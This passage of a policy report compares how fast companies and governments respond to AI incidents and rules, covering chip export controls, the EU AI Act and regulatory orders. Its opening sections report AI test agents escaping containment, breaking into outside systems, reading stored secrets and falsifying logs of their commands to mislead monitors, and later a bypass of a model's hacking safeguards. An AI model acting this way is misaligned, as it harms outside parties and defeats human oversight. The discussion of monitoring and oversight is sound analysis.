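For the test, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its customers' models run with, to measure the most that the models could do. In a later experiment, it ran the test with the standard instructions and software of its public products and found that the tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. This result is preliminary and comes from the company with the most to gain from it. If it holds, the behaviour depended heavily on conditions that OpenAI chose and could change, though a criminal with a model this capable would choose the same conditions.

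On this evidence, the agents changed their methods faster than OpenAI noticed the changes, but weak containment gave them most of the opportunity. Stronger barriers would have helped more than a faster legal response, since the law played no part in the events of those weeks. Containment would need several independent barriers, because the agents got past individual ones by finding previously unknown flaws.

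### Stopping first and asking later

AI agents can do harm in the hours between an alert and the human response. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03. By 14:43 agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and by 15:59 they controlled one of the underlying machines. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37.

OpenAI has since set a much shorter timetable. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a worrying action. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. On 19 July, they would have had to pause it by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets. The new procedure also reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. A trading halt has the same advantage, because it can take effect before anyone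 has explained the problem.

The new monitors read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI says the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning. But no outsider has confirmed the claim, and an alert would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test.

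The records that monitors rely on may also be less secure than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to falsify records of the agents' actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. However, Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which agents had made the record show a different command from the one they ran. All the cases they saw were small trials, and OpenAI may mean a different set of logs. But a monitor that reads only recorded actions could miss a later, more serious use of this technique.

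### Other incidents and the deadlines for reporting them

Besides the July attack, OpenAI's agents got into four accounts at four other online services, Forlini reports. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has described similar escapes from sandboxes, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

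In Australia, the gap between an incident and its disclosure to the authorities was far longer. AI agents gained unauthorised access to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026, and the government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. It is unclear from those dates whether the delay was in detecting the access or in deciding to report it, and each would need a different remedy. OpenAI announced a pause within days of another incident, on 20 September. It had reacted about as quickly in July, when it ended all work on the model mainly responsible six days after the alert.

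Several laws and codes already set deadlines for reporting incidents of various kinds.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach of personal data |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 5 days after becoming aware of a model's part in a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury |
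| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after learning of a safety incident |

All of these deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July came 13 days after the agents got back onto the internet, but it would have met the shortest deadline in the table that could apply, because OpenAI had only made the connection on 20 July. An 84-day gap like the one in the Medicare case would breach every deadline if the company responsible knew from the start, but none if it found out the day before the gap ended. A stricter deadline would not have shortened the eleven and a half days in which OpenAI noticed nothing. It could even reward companies for monitoring less, since they would not have to report incidents they hadn't detected, so a duty to report would have to come with a duty to monitor.

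The laws might also not cover the warnings that mattered most. A 72-hour limit on reporting what the responders found on 27 June would have required a report by 30 June, eleven days before the break-in. But at that stage the responders had traced the activity only inside OpenAI's own network. California's definition of a critical safety incident focuses on death, injury and a greater risk of catastrophe, so it probably wouldn't have covered this, and the EU's AI Act exempts much of developers' testing before release. METR's proposal, as The Decoder describes it, comes closer to filling the gap. AI companies would keep systematic records of such incidents, and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation. METR and Redwood's inquiry in July and August was an early trial of this, although OpenAI set its dates and could remove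 confidential details from the result.

Criminal law is another possible response, but it is slow. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, before either company knew where it came from. Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the attack with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. But Robert Morris released his program onto the internet deliberately, while OpenAI was trying to keep its agents off it, which weakens the comparison. The Act generally requires that someone intended or knew of the unauthorised access, and a prosecutor would struggle to find an employee who did. Morris's case was simpler, yet he wasn't convicted until January 1990, more than a year after the worm had spread across the internet in a night.

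## Chip export controls and the products designed around them

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, can make a new rule binding on the day it announces it. Since 2022 it has used this power to limit China's access to advanced AI chips. Chip designers, lawyers and traders have repeatedly found other ways to supply Chinese firms with computing power, and the bureau has added further restrictions. People rather than AI systems found these workarounds, so the case gives a baseline for how quickly firms respond to a rule without AI.

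### A limit that designers could aim at

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence to send certain chips to China, and the bureau said it would refuse most applications. The bureau wanted to slow China's military modernisation, including weapons design. The rule covered chips that exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to the law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), and that also had a processing score of at least 4,800. This score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

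Nvidia's A100 was then a standard chip for training AI models. Nvidia's published specifications give it 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second. Its score was therefore

312 × 16 = 4,992,

only 4% above the limit, and its transfer rate was exactly at the limit. Nvidia replaced it in China with the A800, which had the same score but a transfer rate of 400. Since the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, the A800 needed no licence.

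The A800's slower link hampered training somewhat, because developers train a large model by dividing the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But each A800 calculated as fast as an A100, and good software can make up for part of the lost transfer speed. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's newer H100 with the same kind of restriction.

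In October 2023 the bureau dropped the transfer-rate condition in its second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to restrict a chip. It also set lower limits that depended on how densely a chip packed its processing power. For a chip as large as Nvidia's next product, the H20, the relevant limit was 2,400. The H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 2,368.

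| Chip | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Processing score | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

Nvidia reduced only the specifications limited by the rule in force at the time. Once the rule stopped limiting the transfer rate between chips, Nvidia raised that rate to 900 gigabytes per second and gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. The H20 was poor for training models but good for running finished ones, which depends heavily on memory speed.

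A numerical limit encourages companies to design chips that fall just below it, because a designer can calculate exactly how much performance to remove, and removing more would reduce sales. A broader standard would have made Nvidia less sure that its chips complied, but it would have created similar doubts for honest exporters.

### Four years of rules and replies

The table below dates each Nvidia product by its first press report. The last column gives the number of days from the export control the product was designed around to that report.

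| Date | Step | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First rule takes effect | – |
| 7 November 2022 | Nvidia offers the A800 | 31 |
| 21 March 2023 | Nvidia offers the H800 | 165 |
| 17 October 2023 | Second rule covers the A800 and H800 | 344 (from the A800) |
| 9 November 2023 | Reports describe the H20 | 23 |
| 9 April 2025 | US government requires a licence for the H20 | 517 |
| 14 July 2025 | Nvidia says the government will allow H20 sales again | 96 |
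| 8 December 2025 | President Trump says he will allow sales of the H200 | – |
| 15 January 2026 | A rule puts this into effect | 38 |

Nvidia appears to have responded to each rule in about a month, while the government took about a year or more to respond to each new chip, but these intervals somewhat exaggerate how quickly Nvidia adapted. The government had told Nvidia by letter on 26 August 2022 that the A100 and H100 needed licences, so the company had 73 days to prepare the A800, not 31. It also started from chips it already made. Reports of a product also come well before deliveries. Nvidia postponed the H20 to early 2024, reportedly because server makers had trouble fitting it into their machines.

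The government cannot have spent much of the 517 days on drafting. The H20's specifications were public within weeks, and the government imposed the licence requirement in a letter to Nvidia that took effect immediately. Officials spent most of the time deciding whether to act. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes how the decision was reversed after only three months.

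The H200, which Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow to be exported to China, was not a redesigned chip and has nearly seven times the H20's processing score. Under the January rule, officials consider applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold to US customers for domestic use, and an outside laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The US government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data described in Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

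Although the United States had approved exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, China restricted imports to encourage its companies to buy domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, Financial Express reports. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related licensed chips to China, without explaining why. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The United States still bans exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

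### Renting the chips instead

Chinese firms also found a legal route that needed no new chip. At first they could order chips through affiliates abroad. When the 2023 rule stopped this, many began renting computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this worked because the bureau had previously advised that its rules did not cover selling computing power, since the provider ships nothing to the user.

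The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access to AI chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited the supply of chips to most of the world, including the countries where Chinese firms rented them. In May, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement came 18 months later. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

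The bureau released the replacement on 15 November 2026, to take effect on publication four days later. Suppliers now need a licence for chips bound for any data centre that will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to a total processing score above 12 million. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

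This is another numerical limit, and a likely response is for a Chinese company to rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres. The drafters expected something like this, since they count data centres that share work as one. Separate groups of 700 chips would be enough to run finished models for customers but much less useful for training a large new model. The limit may therefore restrict training even if companies design their rentals around it.

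Some Chinese developers expect serious trouble. The Korea Times reports that Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the combined US measures a short-term "total lockdown". But Alibaba's chief executive said his company was training its next generation of Qwen models on its own chips. The US cannot stop this by changing which American chips need a licence.

### Smuggling

Drafting export rules faster does little to stop smugglers, because they do not rely on loopholes. They forge papers or lie about the customer, and can do the same under a new rule. US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, alleging that they smuggled billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

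Taiwanese prosecutors accuse a network of sending 74 servers with Nvidia chips to China and trying to send 56 more, which the coast guard seized in May 2026. One of the nine defendants is an Nvidia manager. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia says its own investigation found no sign that he knew of the scheme.

It can be hard to tell smuggling from lawful business. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. If he is right, they may have rented the chips legally abroad or used smuggled ones at home, and no one could tell which from the finished models. A CBS investigation found that Chinese-owned companies based in the United States also obtained advanced chips, and that some leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia, according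 to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Whether such a deal was lawful would depend on its date, the buyer and the ownership of both companies.

New rules can still help investigators by forcing people to keep records. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. US-based companies can receive the chips there without a licence, but the supplier must send the bureau monthly reports on the products. Prosecutors can investigate false statements in these documents, but only if the bureau has inspectors to check them.

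### Binding rules before public comment

Most US agencies must publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule can take effect. The law that governs this procedure makes an exception for military and foreign affairs, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 largely exempts export controls from that law. The Bureau of Industry and Security can therefore issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it.

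The rule's main chip controls took effect on 7 or 21 October 2022, but the public had until 12 December to comment. The Act requires prior comment under a separate procedure for newly identified technologies, but the bureau declined to use it for the chipmaking equipment in the same rule, citing an "urgent need" to counter China's actions. The bureau has continued to work this way. A rule that added controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, took effect on 2 December 2024, three days before its publication, although exporters had until 31 December to comply with some of its controls, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

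Issuing a rule before taking comments keeps customers from stockpiling chips before it takes effect, but it gives outsiders no chance to find mistakes in the draft. Exporters had sent in more than 100 questions by the time the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) held a public briefing, six days after announcing its first rule. Nvidia's A800 appeared while the comment period was still open. A chip engineer who had read the draft could probably have warned the bureau that Nvidia could comply just by slowing the link between chips.

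The same speed may make the 2026 rule legally weaker. WilmerHale doubts that existing law lets the bureau control every remote service the rule covers. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would provide that authority, but Congress has not passed it.

### Why the agency was still slow

Officials can issue a rule overnight and still not know who is using a chip. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, in 2024, after the department's monitoring systems flagged suspicious activity. Department agents inspected the company's premises in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, but the government did not put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist until November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had announced no charges against it by then. Prosecutors have also sought information from Nvidia as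 a witness, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*.

Disagreement inside the government accounts for some of this delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had pressed for months to blacklist Megaspeed, but that the Commerce Department had the final say, according to El País' *EE.UU. abre una causa penal contra Megaspeed*. Trump said the two departments' heads disagreed on how hard to confront China, and called both positions acceptable. The November rule came out only after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal involving a relationship with Megaspeed's founder. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually acknowledges that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

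Controls that need other countries' agreement take even longer. The United States could restrict Nvidia's chips on its own, but companies in Japan and the Netherlands make some of the machines needed to produce advanced chips. Japan's controls on these machines took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, nine and eleven months after the first US rule. Taiwan, where most of Nvidia's processors are made, is only now planning to align its controls with the US measures, NDTV Profit reports. Taiwanese prosecutors have had to charge suspected smugglers under other laws, such as those against forgery.

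### Where AI could save time

AI could help a chip company search for the most profitable design that a new rule permits, by comparing thousands of combinations of processors, links and memory against the limits. This would have saved little work on the A800, because the calculation fits on one line and Nvidia already had a suitable chip. It would help more with a rule that sets many interacting limits. A model could also search for exceptions in the export regulations, which Business Standard compares to the US tax code for complexity. The bureau could run the same searches on a draft rule to find existing chips that would no longer be covered if their makers disabled one feature.

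A factory needs months to make an advanced chip, and AI cannot yet eliminate that wait. Server makers must then build the finished chips into machines, and customers test those machines and adapt their software before relying on them. The H20's postponement happened at this stage, after Nvidia had finished the design.

Renting avoids most of these steps because the chips are already running. Once a Chinese company has signed a contract with another data centre, its engineers can copy a model there and start work within days. AI could help the company find spare capacity and draft the contract faster. The data centre's staff would still have to check who owns the customer, and the November rule makes that check harder to skip.

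## A law that took years and orders that took days

The US Commerce Department can impose new rules on chip exporters overnight because Congress gave it that power in 2018. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, needed a new law to get similar power over AI developers. It proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and could first fine the developer of a model like GPT or Claude on 2 August 2026. Between those dates, an Italian regulator and the Commerce Department each issued an order that took a leading AI product offline within about a day.

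### Where the AI Act's five years went

The later dates in this table come from The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Date | Step | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 588 |
| 6 December 2022 | National governments agree on their position | 594 |
| 14 June 2023 | European Parliament adopts its position | 784 |
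| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and governments reach a deal | 962 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 1,198 |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply | 1,383 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 1,564 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can fine the providers of those models | 1,929 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for most high-risk systems apply, 16 months late | 2,416 |

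Negotiation took half of the 1,929 days before the Commission could fine these providers. Finishing the text and holding the final votes took another 236 days. The last 731 days were a waiting period that legislators wrote into the Act so companies and authorities could prepare.

The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended use. Software for screening job applicants counted as high-risk, for example, and a spam filter did not. This scheme did not fit well with a model that one company trains and thousands of others use for their own purposes. National governments had noticed the gap before ChatGPT came out. Their position, agreed six days after its release, left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk duties would apply to such models. Parliament wrote specific duties for them in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the models, which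 put the whole deal in doubt.

Under the final text, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk.

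A faster legislature might not have done better. If the politicians had finished in 18 months, the Act would have become law before ChatGPT existed. It would probably have included no serious duties for general-purpose models, and the politicians would have had to amend it almost at once.

### The postponements of July 2026

The first amendment to the Act took much less time than the Act itself. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force 250 days later, on 27 July 2026. The legislators had a firm deadline, because the duties for high-risk systems would otherwise have applied from 2 August. The amendment postponed most of these duties to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts to August 2028.

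The amendment was partly a response to delays. According to The Legal 500, its preamble cites the late arrival of technical standards, which companies need in order to know what compliance involves, and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The Indian Express also gives a political reason, the fear that regulation would weaken Europe against the United States and China. Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the Act who left the Commission in 2024, told the newspaper that officials had meant to "pass the law and think about implementation later".

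The delay will also have lasting effects, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its maker later changes the design significantly. Sellers of recruitment software therefore have 16 more months to launch products that may never have to comply. The exemption is narrower for systems meant for public authorities.

The same amendment also tightened the law. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A general image generator breaks the ban if such output is reasonably foreseeable and its provider lacks adequate safeguards, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). The preamble describes adequate safeguards as ones that reflect the state of the art. This is a standard, so providers will have to improve their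 safeguards as the technology changes, even if the law is not amended again. Standards also bring uncertainty, and the Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines were still a draft when the ban took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027.

### What the Commission can change without a new law

The Commission can raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold itself. Parliament or the national governments can block the change within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The Commission can also declare that a particular model below the threshold carries systemic risk, based on evidence such as its abilities or number of users. This power partly answers the criticism in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a threshold based on training computation misses gains from computation used when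 the model runs.

The Commission can add uses to the AI Act's high-risk list within areas that the list already covers, such as recruitment. Independent experts drafted the code of practice that spells out the duties for general-purpose models, and revising it doesn't require a vote in Parliament. But the Commission can't alter the list of bans, the starting dates or the scope of the Act on its own, and it needed the Omnibus to change the first two.

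Using these powers requires staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. A scientific panel of 60 experts, which can warn the Commission about a risky model, has existed only since June 2026, according to The Indian Express.

Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In November, it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on how many incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In an open letter, campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary,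 fines or removal from the market.

### Why tests before release are largely exempt

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a developer puts a model or system on the market or into service. Legislators built it like EU laws on toys or machinery, where duties begin when a product reaches customers. They also wanted to protect scientific freedom and spare laboratories the paperwork for experiments that might never become products.

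This made sense when the main danger came from what customers would do with a finished product. It fits the attack on Hugging Face poorly, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test and OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and agents that escape from a laboratory don't clearly fit that definition. The Indian Express calls it a murky area for enforcement.

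A company with a systemic-risk model on the EU market must assess risks from the model's development as well as its use. The Commission can therefore ask about laboratory practices, at least for models that customers can already buy.

A faster legislature could have left the same gap. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous AI system to slow down or stop. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during "structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Because of these limits, it probably wouldn't have covered the attack that prompted it.

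### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy acted against ChatGPT before the AI Act became law. On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. The authority's president signed the order alone under an urgency procedure. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day.

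The Garante's objections went well beyond the fault. It said OpenAI had not told people it was using their data, had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, produced false statements about real people, and did not check users' ages. On 11 April the Garante published conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI met enough of them for the service to return on 28 April, 29 days after the order.

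OpenAI published an explanation of how it used personal data in training and gave Europeans a form to object to that use. It said it could not yet correct the model's errors, so it let people ask for the deletion of false information about themselves. Users had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. None of this required a new model, so OpenAI could do it within a month. A child could easily get past the age check by lying, and the Garante gave OpenAI until September to introduce a better one.

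Italian users adapted within days. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days, then recovered, while more people used tools to get around the block.

The Garante was able to issue its order just 120 days after ChatGPT's launch because it already had the power to do so. The order rested on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied from May 2018, more than six years after the Commission proposed it. The final decision in the case did not come until December 2024, nearly 21 months after the order, when the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI said it would appeal.

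### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected security partners. Both were offline worldwide three days later.

The Commerce Department's order was narrower than that. Its letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Americans could have kept using them. But the requirement took effect at once and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive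 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

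Both grounds are open to challenge. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who gets an answer from the model never receives its parameters or code, and that the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. WilmerHale raised a similar doubt about the November rule on renting chips. The regulation also applies to particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreigner in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this breadth unprecedented.

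The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including much weaker ones. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but the department has not published evidence against it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision followed "our evaluation of the risks". He said other departments had not reviewed the letter because such letters don't require it, according to S&P Global (2026).

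On 26 June a second letter allowed certain US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The department dropped the whole requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models, quickly report serious ways around its safeguards, and provide computing power for research.

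| | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Claude Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to order | 120 days | 3 days |
| Order to return of service | 29 days | 19 days |
| Law behind the order | GDPR, adopted 2016 | Export Control Reform Act, 2018 |
| Published by the authority | The order and conditions for lifting it | Neither; Bloomberg obtained the letter |
| Main changes by the company | Privacy notices, objection form, age confirmation | New classifier, promises to the government |

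The Commerce Department issued its order three days after the product's launch, which is extremely fast for a government. It did so by skipping most of the work that slows other institutions, such as consulting the public and other departments. But the order targeted users' nationality, although the stated worry was what the model could do, and the department published no conditions for lifting it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, which left a court one week to rule before the order ended.

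The letter stopped the activity before anyone had settled what was wrong, as a trading halt does. But a trading halt has a known trigger and usually ends within minutes, while Anthropic's customers could not predict when this stoppage would start or end. The company said it supports a government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts.

### Delay and refusal in Washington

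Ten days before the Fable letter, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order states that the scheme does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The administration then imposed a licence requirement on one company. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to release its GPT-5.6 models only to vetted partners at first. Since the administration was able to take these steps, slow procedures alone don't explain why it lacks general rules for AI.

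In April 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, read Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview and crossed the House floor during votes that day to speak to Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI. The two quickly drafted a bill to require safety tests, The Indian Express reports. A draft by the pair was public by 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers.

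The bill had stalled by early September, when LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no step after its referral to committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The House did pass a bill that week on who pays for data centres' electricity.

According to The Indian Express, some members wanted to wait until after the November elections, and others were reluctant to restrict an industry that Trump wanted free of regulation. Companies lobbied hard. Members also disagreed about the details, especially how far federal rules should override state ones. People on both sides of that last dispute want a federal law, so it is neither slowness nor refusal.

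Imagining the same institution with procedures twice as fast is one way to separate delay from refusal. Europe's standards bodies would have finished earlier, giving the EU less reason to postpone, but the FRONTIER Act would have met the same opponents in the same committee, only sooner. A government that considers a control and rejects it has responded, and may be right. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, Brett Guthrie, a Republican House member, opposes slowing down AI because he believes China would carry on, though he supports safeguards against specific dangers. Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States would reject "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

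Knowing whether a law was delayed or refused doesn't help the people harmed in the meantime, but it does affect the remedy. Shorter procedures can fix a delay, while a refusal lasts until those responsible change their minds or lose an election.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that voters gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, and that more than half told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to add duties for AI systems that help build new models, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The new majorities, 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, fall short of the two-thirds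 needed to override a presidential veto.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting can also be a reasonable response to ignorance. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change only while its effects are unknown, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. He recalled that in the first decade of the twentieth century, a British royal commission on the motor car regarded dust from untarred roads as the most serious problem.

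The AI Act's drafters had the same difficulty in 2021, when they focused on uses such as recruitment and facial recognition. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said of the Act's adoption in 2024, "We couldn't even conceive of what AI is now able to do".

The other half of the dilemma, that change is difficult later, applies less well to ChatGPT and Fable 5. Unlike cars, both products could be withdrawn in an evening, because customers reach them through OpenAI's and Anthropic's own servers. Stopping such a model remains technically easy even when its abilities are well known, but the disruption to people who depend on it grows. That disruption was probably modest for a four-month-old chatbot in 2023 and would be much greater for the AI services that businesses use today. An open-weight model is easy to withdraw only until the day it is published, however little anyone knows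 about it by then.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much and advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct. The EU followed this advice for the computing threshold, which the Commission can adjust as evidence comes in, but not for the testing exemption. The exemption for older high-risk systems goes against the advice because each month of postponement adds products that the law may never cover.

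### The case for changing the law rarely

Some lawyers don't think law should try to keep up with technology at all. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that people have repeatedly marveled at an invention, then feared it, then legislated, from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT. The resulting laws are often brittle, because legislators must guess where a technology is going. Large companies have the most to gain from shaping such laws, and agencies find them hard to update. The general law on negligence, contracts, fraud and crime already applies to new technology, and judges can adapt it case by case. Dickinson doesn't oppose every new law, but thinks changes should be "rare, modest, and general".

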